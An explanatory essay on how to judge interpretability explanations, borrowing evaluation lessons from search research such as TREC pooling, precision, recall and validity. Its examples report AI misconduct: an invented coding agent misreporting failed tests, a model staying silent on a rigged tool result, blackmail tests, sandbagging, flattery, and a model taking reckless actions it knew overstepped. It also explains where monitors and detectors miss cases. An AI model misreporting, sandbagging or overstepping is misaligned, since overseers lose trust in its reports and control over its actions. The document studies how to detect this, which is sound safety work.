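# How to Judge Whether an Interpretability Explanation Is Good Enough to Rely On

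## Interpretability explanations and the science of scoring search systems

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. An interpretability explanation is a claim about this process, such as that some part of the model represents a particular thing, or that the model gave an answer for a particular reason. Researchers usually publish explanations with scores, and offer a high score as a sign that the explanation is right. AI developers now consult explanations when they check models for dangerous behaviour before release, so a misleading score can do harm.

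Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have dealt with a closely related problem since the 1950s. A search system returns documents, people judge whether they are useful, and the resulting scores influence which systems get built. These researchers have documented many ways in which such scores mislead, and much of what they learned applies to interpretability with little change.

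### Looking inside a model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms the lists through a stack of layers, and converts the result back into text. The numbers in between are called activations. A neuron is a unit of the network that supplies one number to a list. The same neuron may take high values on both academic citations and Korean text, which makes it hard to label. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they can take to represent a single concept.

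A test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, illustrates these terms. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the tool's different result, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. The transcript alone does not show whether the model was concealing the discrepancy, silently correcting the error or failing to process the tool's output.

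Among the model's features the researchers found one that was active on numbers ending in 91. To find features of this sort, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all of the weights $a_i$ are zero. With invented numbers, the activation at the end of the arithmetic problem might be 4.1 times "ends in 91" plus 2.3 times "addition", plus a remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training doesn't name the directions it finds, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which a feature is most active and write the label.

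A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For the 491 case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to one output. One of two competing features, "ends in 91", came from an answer the model had computed while still processing the question. The other, "ends in 92", came from the tool's output and had less influence on the reply.

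A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property. To build one for deception, they would collect activations $h$ from statements they know to be honest or dishonest, then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the dishonest ones. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples, and any errors in the labels carry over to the probe.

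### Four kinds of explanation

These tools produce claims of quite different shapes, and a score that suits one shape may be useless for another.

A text description of a feature, such as "this feature is active on numbers ending in 91", is a claim about how one unit behaves across all inputs. The description is too narrow if the feature also responds to 91 written out in words, and too broad if the feature responds to these numbers only in arithmetic.

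A claim about a mechanism is a claim about why a behaviour happened. In the tool case, it would be that the model computed 491 on its own before it called the tool, and that its answer drew more on that earlier result than on the tool's. From such a claim, we can predict what would change if we altered the parts it describes.

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It is meant only to separate inputs that have a property from inputs that lack it, and need not include an account of how the model works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a detector for evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model has identified its situation as a test. For each transcript they sampled 50 positions in the model's responses, obtained a written description of the activation at each, and had a grading model check the descriptions for references to testing. They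 flagged the transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. The detector flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, reports corresponding rates of 26% on problems from a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share.

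The written descriptions inside that detector are another kind of explanation, a free-text reading of one internal state. There are two main ways to get one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. One of their tests used 20 models that other researchers had trained, each to hint at a secret word without stating it. They passed activations from these models to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle was right only 21% of the time, but that was a large improvement on the 4% achieved by the best earlier method that looked at internals.

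The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does not need a question as input. One model turns an activation into a paragraph of text, a second turns the paragraph back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In the tool case, the reading at the position where the model gave its answer referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but readings at earlier positions did not. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of the readings. The readings also contain clear errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one reading named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

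In practice the four kinds overlap. The awareness detector is built by aggregating free-text readings. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers turned an activation oracle into a detector by asking it to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment" and comparing how strongly its output favoured each word. The attribution graph depends on feature labels, so a mistake in the label "ends in 91" also makes the account of the mechanism wrong.

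### The Cranfield design and TREC

Search evaluation was also improvised at first. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes a 1953 experiment in which two groups compared their library catalogues on 98 requests. Each group judged for itself which documents were relevant, and their judgements differed greatly because one group read the requests more liberally. Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, saw the trouble this caused and decided to use one central set of judgements in his own tests.

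Cleverdon's second collection, from the early 1960s, fixed the form the field still uses. He took about 200 recent research papers, mostly in aeronautics, and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed. The documents were 1,400 titles and abstracts from the papers' reference lists. The authors rated their own references for relevance on a five-point scale. Cleverdon's students then checked every document against every question, over 300,000 pairs, and went back to the authors with anything they thought had been missed. The finished collection contained documents, queries, and a record of which documents are relevant to which queries. Anyone could score a search system by running the queries and comparing the output with the record.

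The design works by leaving out most of real searching. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, lists the simplifications: the documents and the searcher's needs stay fixed, relevance means being on the right topic, the relevance of one document does not depend on what the searcher has already read, and one set of judgements stands for all users. None of these is true of real users, but researchers accepted them because they made experiments cheap and repeatable.

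By 1990 the available collections were far too small to persuade companies whose systems searched millions of documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responded with the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which has run every year since 1992. NIST sends documents and queries to research groups, the groups return ranked lists, NIST's assessors judge the returned documents, and everybody meets to discuss the scores. In TREC's early years, the typical query came with a paragraph defining what would count as relevant. For a query on foreign textile imports, the paragraph specified that the impact on the US industry could be positive or negative, and listed what "textile industry" included. Assessors counted a document as relevant if any part of it was, however small.

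The collections were too large for Cleverdon's complete checking. According to the overview article *TREC*, a standard collection held 800,000 to a million documents and 50 queries. At two judgements a minute, judging 800,000 documents for every query would take about 40,000 working days. Assessors therefore judged only the documents that at least one participating system had ranked near the top, a procedure called pooling, and the scoring treated all other documents as not relevant. Pooling still required about 73,000 judgements a year, or 75 person-days, according to Sanderson.

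### Six quantities from one table

Suppose that a collection holds 1,000 documents, that 20 of them are relevant to a query, and that a search system returns 30.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not retrieved | 5 | 965 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Cleverdon observed that raising one usually lowers the other, since a broader query retrieves more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. A system can reach 100% recall by returning the entire collection.

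F1 combines the two in a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the table, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.60. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low. A system that returned all 1,000 documents would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, which looks respectable, but F1 is about 0.04.

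The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant documents that the system retrieved, which here is 15 out of 980, or about 1.5%. Search researchers call it fallout, and Sanderson notes that they hardly ever report it. This may be because a rate of 1.5% sounds excellent even though, as the table shows, half of the documents the searcher receives are irrelevant.

The discrepancy comes from the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, which is 2% here. A low base rate also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, a poor measure. The system in the table classifies 980 of 1,000 documents correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but a system that returned nothing would have the same accuracy. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give a similar example with about a million documents, in which a search with a precision of one third and a recall of one quarter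 is still more than 99.9% accurate.

All of these figures except the base rate depend on where the system stops returning documents, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen relevant document higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. With 20 relevant and 980 irrelevant documents, there are 19,600 such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the relevant document scores higher, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every relevant document scores higher than every irrelevant one. AUROC can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table doesn't record the order of documents within each row. Depending on that order, it could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.996.

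AUROC also ignores the base rate, which matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose the collection grows to 10,000 documents, but the number of relevant ones stays at 20 and the system keeps the same recall and false-positive rate. The system still finds 15 relevant documents, but it now also returns about 153 irrelevant ones, so precision falls from 50% to about 9%. If the added documents resemble the old irrelevant ones, AUROC stays the same.

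The table also describes a deception detector's results if we replace documents with conversations and "relevant" with "deceptive". The 30 retrieved items become 30 alarms, half of them false, and the 5 in the lower left are the deceptive conversations that nobody looks at.

### How far the comparison holds

Interpretability researchers have borrowed much of this vocabulary. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes one test as similar to precision, which checks whether texts written from a feature's description activate the feature, and another as similar to recall, which checks whether the description matches texts already known to activate it. According to the survey of such measures in *Circuit Insights* (2025), some researchers have a language model grade how well a text fits a description on a scale from 0 to 3, much as Cleverdon's authors graded their references, and then summarise the grades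 as an AUROC.

Interpretability and search evaluation both score systems against judgements that are in short supply. People cannot judge feature descriptions at scale any more easily than they can judge documents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the grading model behind their awareness detector, two of them read 186 descriptions and agreed with the grader on 97%, but they had to trust it on the descriptions they did not read. The judgements are also incomplete, since TREC's assessors saw an average of 1,464 documents per query, under 0.2% of a collection of 800,000. Sampling at random would not have helped, because a random sample of any reasonable size contains almost no relevant documents. Random sampling fails in the same way for a feature that is active on one text in a million, or a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million.

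Two people who assess the same document for the same query often disagree, and for decades critics cited this as a flaw in the whole Cranfield design. Search researchers concluded that disagreement changes the systems' scores but seldom their order. Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton showed this in 1968, when they compared three versions of a search engine using two sets of judgements for 48 queries and got the same order with both sets. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports the same pattern for a modern TREC collection, where agreement among assessors was low but the rankings of systems were stable.

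That defence is weaker for interpretability than it looks, because it protects only comparisons between systems, averaged over many queries. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides, Voorhees, one of TREC's long-time organisers, says that the absolute value of a score means nothing and that only differences within one collection count. Someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs something closer to an absolute verdict on that one explanation. There is some evidence that, in interpretability too, average scores can stay stable while individual results change. Tests in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the language model that writes the feature descriptions. On a common measure, in which a judge uses the description to pick out activating texts, the average score hardly changed, but the list of the most interpretable features differed substantially depending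 on which model wrote the descriptions.

The comparison fails completely when it comes to what a judge can inspect. A searcher can read a document and see whether it helps. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) reserve the name "gold" for judgements by a person who both knows the subject and had the need behind the query, and they use these judgements as the standard for checking every other kind. Cleverdon's authors came close to this, since the questions were their own. No one can judge an activation this way. Anthropic acknowledges that its own method has this problem, because no one knows what an activation encodes and so no one can check directly whether a reading of it is accurate.

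Some parts of the answer key do exist. Researchers can measure whether a feature was active on a given text without relying on a judge, so they can test a description by how well it predicts activity. But they can't tell from that measurement what the feature stands for. "Ends in 91" might match every text that anyone has tried even if the feature stands for another concept that happens to coincide with it in those texts. Similarly, anyone can check a free-text reading's statements about the input against the input itself, which is how researchers caught the invented Korean chronicle. There is no such original against which to check its statements about the model's reasoning. Soboroff's warning that evaluations measure "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe" was addressed to people who could at least read the documents.

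Researchers work around this gap by building cases where they know the answer because they put it there, as with the 20 models and their secret words, or by checking whether a measurement moves in the direction it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the second method to study evaluation awareness. They compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, and intervened on the activations to raise or lower the model's apparent recognition of a test. Each time, the rate at which the detector flagged transcripts changed as they had predicted. This is decent evidence that the detector tracks something about testing across many transcripts, but it doesn't show whether any single transcript it flags is a true case.

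## Stating the decision and the claim before choosing a score

If a detector's output moves in the right direction across many transcripts, an auditor can use it to choose which transcripts to read first. An engineer who wants to halt an AI agent whenever the detector flags it needs better evidence, and a company that wants to call a model safe because the detector flagged nothing needs even stronger evidence. A score that is good enough for one decision may be worthless for another, so no score can certify an explanation in general. Certifying an explanation means judging, on stated evidence, that people may rely on it for one named decision.

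### One feature and three uses

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer is about to release a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The developer's interpretability team finds an SAE feature that is most active when a program has failed its tests and the agent tells the user that it passed. They label the feature "the model is misreporting its tool results". To check the label, they write 100 transcripts that contain a misreport and 100 that don't, and choose a threshold for the feature's activity. The feature exceeds the threshold on 80 of the misreports and 5 of the honest transcripts, so its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

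An auditor wants to use the feature for leads on which sessions to read. An engineer wants to use it as an alarm that pauses the agent as soon as the feature exceeds the threshold. The release committee wants to cite the feature's inactivity as evidence that the agent reports its results honestly.

Suppose the agent misreports in 1% of real sessions and the feature performs as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 contain a misreport. The feature flags 80 of these, along with 495 honest sessions.

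The flags should be useful to the auditor. About one flagged session in seven contains a misreport, compared with one in a hundred sessions picked at random, and a wrong lead takes only a few minutes to read. Even a somewhat inaccurate label would do little damage, because the auditor reads the session and judges it on what it contains. A lead only has to be better than the auditor's other ways of choosing what to read, and point to something the auditor can check.

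The same numbers are a problem for the engineer, because six out of seven pauses would interrupt honest work before anyone has checked anything. People would probably turn the alarm off within a week. The engineer needs to know how often the feature exceeds this threshold on real sessions, at the real base rate. The label also matters more here, since pausing the agent may be the wrong response if the feature is active on any failed test.

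The committee would be relying on the 9,425 sessions without a flag. If recall is 80%, these contain the other 20 misreports, about 0.2%, but the team measured recall on misreports they had written themselves. An agent that misreports in a way they didn't think of might never activate the feature, and nobody would discover the mistake because nobody reads the unflagged sessions. The committee needs evidence that the feature would have been active if the agent had misreported, including in ways the team did not anticipate.

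The three uses can't be strictly ranked by difficulty, because a feature can suit one and not another. A feature that is rarely active but always right makes an excellent alarm, but its silence is almost no evidence that a session is honest. If a feature is active on every misreport and on half of all honest sessions, it would give too many false positives to serve as an alarm, though its silence would be informative. Relying on silence is still usually the hardest use to justify, because a lead or an alarm gives people something to inspect afterwards.

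The evaluation-awareness detector of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how the absence of a flag can mislead. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario looked like a test in a larger share of transcripts than the detector flagged. One cause was that the detector sampled only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). But even readings taken right next to the written remarks contained no mention of testing. The researchers recommend using the detector to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

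### A lead that anyone could check

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how well an explanation can work as a lead. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the system card, its report on the model's tests, Anthropic reproduces a late-night English message that the model answered in Russian, from an unhappy user who mentions drinking vodka.

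The auditors' free-text readings of the activations mentioned Russian several words before "vodka", the seemingly obvious cue, appeared. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at that earlier point. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the readings of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, for the names of languages. In all five, the readings named the reply's language long before the model began to write in it. The readings hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so they weren't simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

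The auditors wondered why a model would put so much weight on a user's native language when the prompt gave so little reason to. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the team later found training data matching this description.

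The team could accept this result without trusting the readings, because the readings suggested where to look and the training examples were ordinary text that anyone on the team could check. If the readings had been wrong, the team would have wasted time on a search. The match does not prove that those examples caused the switching. Proving that would require retraining the model without them. The researchers also chose to report this success, so estimating how good the method is at producing leads would require knowing how many of its suggestions turned up nothing useful.

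In the same audit's 491 case, where the tool was rigged, Anthropic's first analysis found active features related to deception, so the auditors investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user. The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent cause, the model's own earlier calculation, and the deception features were active only after the model had given its answer. The features were a useful lead for investigators who went on to check them, but an automatic alarm that treated their activity as proof of intended deception would have been wrong.

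### Why early web tests found no use for hyperlinks

Stating the decision settles which errors matter most. But a test can still fail because it measures something the decision doesn't depend on, as happened to search researchers at the end of the 1990s.

Participants in the 1999 Web Track, TREC's annual series of tests on web pages, tested whether the links between pages help a search engine. *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) reports that 20 of the 44 sets of results they submitted used links in some way, including PageRank, the link-based score associated with Google. Adding links to a system usually made its results worse, though mostly by a tiny amount, and the few large differences were all negative. Two groups reported no correlation between a page's relevance and any measure based on links.

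One possible cause was that the collection had few links between different websites. The organisers built a new one with many more, and in 2000 participants submitted 105 sets of results, 27 of which used links. The gains from using links were again inconsistent and at best very small, even when the scoring gave much more weight to highly relevant pages. By the usual standards this was strong evidence that links helped little, since many independent teams had tried many methods on two collections and obtained the same answer.

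The answer was wrong for web search because web users had a different task. The judges looked only at each page's text and decided whether it was relevant to the topic. Someone who types "space exploration" into a search engine would usually prefer NASA's home page to a news report about a Jupiter probe, however relevant the report. Hawking and Craswell mention that about 40 million pages matched the query "Microsoft" at the time, and that searchers expected the company's official home page at the top. Links help to pick out the important pages among the relevant ones, but the judgements gave almost no credit for importance. At a meeting in April 2000, representatives of several search companies, including Google's Larry Page, had made a similar complaint about TREC's tasks.

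In 2001 the Web Track added a task in which the only correct answer was the home page of a named organisation or person. The text of links to a page now helped a lot, as did the form of the page's address, although simple link counts and PageRank helped less. The choice of task could even reverse which systems did better. TREC's research systems beat commercial search engines when judges assessed relevance to a topic, but the commercial engines were far better when other researchers tested home-page finding.

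The 1999 and 2000 experiments were sound tests of whether links help find text on a topic. The mistake was to draw a conclusion from them about web search in general. More teams and data could not have exposed that mistake, because every team used the same kind of judgement.

### The two gaps

Thomas and colleagues use the hyperlink story to introduce their account of validity, the degree to which an evaluation reflects what people care about. They distinguish between a system, the evaluation that scores it, and the target the evaluation stands in for. The score measures the gap between system and evaluation, but the gap between evaluation and target is much harder to measure, and they argue researchers have put relatively little effort into closing it.

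In the invented case, the system is the feature with its threshold, the evaluation is the set of 200 written transcripts, and the target is misreporting by the released agent in real use. The 80% recall measures how well the feature agrees with the transcripts, not how well the transcripts represent real misreports. If the team trained a better SAE and recall rose to 95%, the gap between the feature and the transcripts would narrow, but the gap between the transcripts and real misreports might not.

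An evaluation is only useful if it measures the target more accurately than the system does. Search researchers have usually ensured this by using human judges who may take days and have a full description of what the searcher wanted, while the search engine has to answer within a second from a few keywords. The interpretability team has a similar advantage for one version of its claim, because it can compare the agent's reply with the log of what the tool returned, which is better evidence than the feature. It doesn't have this advantage for a claim about what the agent intended, because no log records that.

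The best way to check an evaluation also depends on its purpose. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft found that comparing pairs of results gave them an evaluation suited to experiments on new versions of a system, while accuracy on individual results gave them one better suited to debugging, and they use both. By the same reasoning, the auditor in the invented case can be satisfied if sessions with misreports generally rank above honest ones, but the engineer needs individual decisions to be right.

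### Six principles, applied to the feature

Thomas and colleagues offer six principles for judging and improving the validity of an evaluation. The first, which they consider the hardest and most important, is to define the target precisely enough that an independent researcher could apply the definition consistently. "The model is misreporting its tool results" is not precise enough, because it could mean that the reply contradicts the tool's output, that the model internally registers the contradiction, or that the model intends to mislead the user. The 491 transcript counts as misreporting under the first two definitions but not the third.

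Thomas and colleagues find it helpful to start with clear examples of bad results and then decide how to treat ambiguous ones. The team would have to decide whether an agent misreports when it omits a warning, or when it silently corrects a result it has good reason to think is wrong. The engineer may be content with a definition based on contradiction, but the committee probably wants to rule out intentional deception. Transcripts that the team sorted by contradiction alone can't support a claim about intent.

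Once the target is clear, the measurement should behave as theory predicts, which Thomas and colleagues call theoretical consistency. If the feature tracks misreporting, its activity should rise when the team changes the tool's output from "passed" to "failed" and leaves the agent's claim of success unchanged. The activity should fall when they rewrite the reply to admit the failure. If the activity stays high, the feature probably represents failed tests, and the label is wrong even though the feature did well on the 200 transcripts. A feature that represents a plan to misreport should also be active before the false statement, but the deception features in the 491 case were not.

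The third principle is reliability, which means that a repeated measurement should give about the same result. To test this, researchers can run the same evaluation twice, draw a fresh sample of cases, or make changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions to a language model judge. They should also check whether the result changes when they group the data differently. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, experiment results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person. The interpretability team faces the same choice, because a feature that rarely exceeds its threshold on a single message will exceed it at least once in a much larger share of 200-message sessions. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, as the Web Track's consistent results on links showed.

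The team can also compare the evaluation with other measures of the same thing, a check known as concurrent validity. They could train a probe on honest and dishonest reports, or ask a language model to read the transcripts, and see whether the results agree with the feature. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures may be responding to the same wrong cue. Thomas and colleagues point out that a new relevance measure may agree with users' clicks because both respond to search terms in a page's title rather than to relevance. Similarly, the feature and the probe might both respond to the word "passed" after an error message. If they disagree, the team can't tell from that alone which one is wrong.

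Agreement with the target itself, or predictive validity, is better evidence. Ideally, researchers compare the evaluation with gold judgements. Where these are scarce, they can deliberately make a good result worse and check whether the score falls. Thomas and colleagues have done this by switching off spelling correction in web search and by removing sources from generated answers. Because researchers control how much they damage the result, they also learn how sensitive the evaluation is. The interpretability team could take honest sessions in which some tests failed and alter the final report so that it conceals one failure, then five, then all of them. If the feature exceeds its threshold only when the report conceals every failure, the committee should not cite a reading below the threshold as evidence against smaller misreports.

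Even judgements by real users can measure the wrong thing. Thomas and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that flatters people scores well, and relying too heavily on the ratings contributed to a version that endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The last principle is to examine individual results and accept that some invalidity will remain. In one study that Thomas and colleagues describe, language models judged the relevance of documents, and their overall agreement with people looked reasonable. Experts had to read the disagreements to discover that the models were wrongly judging documents relevant because of simple keyword matches. The interpretability team should read all five of its false alarms and all twenty of its misses. If most of the misses come from long sessions, for example,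 the overall recall of 80% is misleading for an agent that works for hours. Some disagreement will persist whatever the team does. When people judge two nearly identical documents for the same need, their second verdict matches their first only 76% to 85% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues also recommend recording the conditions under which an evaluation has proved valid. For the invented feature, the record would include the model version, languages, kinds of tool and session lengths tested. An auditor can safely use the feature outside those conditions to look for leads, but a committee that takes reassurance from the fact that it did not activate there has no evidence that it works under those conditions.

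### How much weight developers give to interpretability

In its 2026 release documents, Anthropic uses interpretability mostly to find and interpret troubling behaviour. For Opus 4.6, it chose a list of concepts in advance, including deception and distress, identified SAE features for them, and monitored those features on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training. A language model then filtered the flagged transcripts for notable cases. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the corresponding work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the threshold was the 99th percentile of a feature's activity and that the search found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. A threshold based on rank makes sense for finding leads because it limits how much there is to read and doesn't require knowing beforehand how many flags are correct.

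According to the same summary, the auditors treated a concept in the free-text readings of Mythos Preview as solid evidence if it recurred across many positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring statements were more often true. However, they could test this only for statements about the input text, and an audit depends on statements about the model's reasoning.

Interpretability can also make a verdict on a model less favourable. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping as it acted, whereas its behaviour alone could have suggested that it wasn't.

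Interpretability can also help test how far to trust a good result on a behavioural test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed directions in the activations that represent being tested, then repeated its automated audits. Suppressing one of these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while suppressing unrelated directions had much less effect. The original audits may therefore have made the model look somewhat better than it would be in real use. Anthropic also offers another interpretation, that noticing a suspicious set-up is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

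A null interpretability result plays a smaller part, and Anthropic qualifies it. To look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, the company had a language model grade 1,000 transcripts and a researcher review the suspicious ones. It also compared about 200 tasks across versions of the model for unexplained drops in performance. The system card describes this work before it mentions a preliminary interpretability investigation, which found no evidence of sandbagging on a set of biology questions. Anthropic notes that these questions are distinct from its formal tests of dangerous abilities, and that its assessment could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words. This seems about the right weight for the finding. Giving it more would require knowing how often the same investigation detects sandbagging in a model known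 to do it.

Arguments that a model as a whole is safe combine many kinds of evidence. Anthropic argues in its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 that the model does not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report's appendices cover monitoring of the model's coding work and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and the model's limited ability to keep secrets or reason in ways that people can't read. Because each conclusion rests on so many kinds of evidence, an outsider can hardly tell how much it would change if one interpretability finding proved wrong.

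Some arguments rely on tests finding no new problems compared with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) recalls that the company had judged an earlier and more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and adds that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This comparison requires less of the tests than an absolute claim would, because they only need to be as sensitive to problems in the new model as they were in the old one. But any problem the tests missed in the old model also undermines the conclusion about the new one.

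Critics doubt that such absences mean much. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who grants that Mythos probably looks more aligned than any earlier model. Yudkowsky compares it to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service examination, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics because he is able to predict what the examiners want. On this view, nobody knows the model's goals, and interpretability is not yet advanced enough to identify them.

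Apollo Research, an outside tester of Opus 4.6, took a similar position about its own results. Apollo tests models for signs of deception and scheming. It found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary work, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it provided no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, co-written by Apollo, that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

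## Building the test cases and the answer key

Apollo reached no verdict because it couldn't tell how well its test cases reflected the model's normal behaviour. An explanation's score also depends on the test cases, and on an answer key that records the correct label for each. Nobody can label every case in a large population, so researchers have to choose which ones to label, and their choice can favour some methods over others without anyone noticing.

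### Pooling in a small example

TREC's organisers use pooling to choose which documents to judge. For example, they might collect the top three documents from each of two search systems, A and B. If A returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and B returns 2, 4 and 5, the pool contains five documents. A judge reads these and marks 1, 2 and 4 as relevant. Every other document, read or unread, counts as irrelevant.

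Documents 6 and 7 are also relevant, but the organisers don't know this. A year later, someone tests a new system, C, against the same key, and C returns documents 2, 6 and 7.

| System | Returns | Precision by the key | True precision | Recall by the key | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| B | 2, 4, 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| C | 2, 6, 7 | 33% | 100% | 33% | 60% |

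The key overstates the recall of A and B because it omits two of the five relevant documents. It also ranks C last, although C is the best of the three.

Soboroff (2010) concedes that the assumption behind pooling is plainly untrue. The most recent retrieval collection with complete judgements that he knew of dated from 1998 and had 43,000 documents. The practical question is how large these two errors are in real collections.

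### Missing documents and biased documents

In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) looked for both errors in TREC's collections and found a large error in recall. TREC's judges usually read the top 100 documents from each system, and Zobel extrapolated that reading the top 500 would roughly double the number of relevant documents found. In an earlier check by Donna Harman, which Sanderson reports, judging documents ranked from 101 to 200 also turned up more relevant documents, 11% more for one year's collection and 21% more for the next.

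Comparisons between systems held up much better. For each system, Zobel deleted from the key the relevant documents that only that system had contributed, then scored it again as though it had never taken part. If C had contributed to the pool in the example, this test would cut its precision from 100% to 33%. The scores of TREC's real systems hardly changed. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) gives the average change as 0.5% for one collection and 2.2% for another, about as much as scores change when different people judge the documents. Voorhees adds that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics.

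An auditor who only wants to know which of two tools is better can therefore use an incomplete key, but the release committee in the invented case needs a complete one because its argument depends on recall.

Buckley and colleagues then found a collection in which comparisons failed as well. It held about a million news stories, and judges had read the top 55 documents from each of 50 sets of results. One set came from a system that built its query for each topic from the 250 most frequent terms in documents that judges had marked relevant in an older collection. Its results were mediocre overall, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pool were relevant ones that no other system had contributed. No set of results in the history of TREC's main collections had a higher share of such documents. When the researchers deleted them from the key, the system's score fell by 23%. The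 next largest fall was 12%, and all the others were 8% or less.

The other systems sensibly ranked documents containing words from the topic's title first. In a small collection, these documents run out before the judges stop reading, so other kinds of relevant documents also enter the pool. In a large collection, documents with title words fill the pool. The relevant documents in the answer key then mostly contain title words, and a system that is good at finding the others gets little credit.

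The organisers had expected this pool to be good because the contributing systems were so varied. They discovered the problem only because the odd system happened to take part. Buckley and colleagues point out that the leave-out test detects nothing when all the contributors find the same documents, because no system then has unique finds to delete. In 2010, Sanderson knew of no other system that would have been scored so unfairly if it had been left out of the pool, but added that few researchers look for such cases.

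### Repairing the key

The leave-out test diagnoses the problem. A stricter version removes the documents found by a whole research group, because one group's systems tend to return similar documents. There are also ways to reduce the damage.

One option is to ignore unjudged documents instead of counting them as irrelevant. In the example, C's list shrinks to document 2, and its precision rises from 33% to 100%. This is fairer to C, but the score is now based on a single document. It also doesn't remove the bias, because a key full of title words still contains few of the documents that an unusual system is good at finding.

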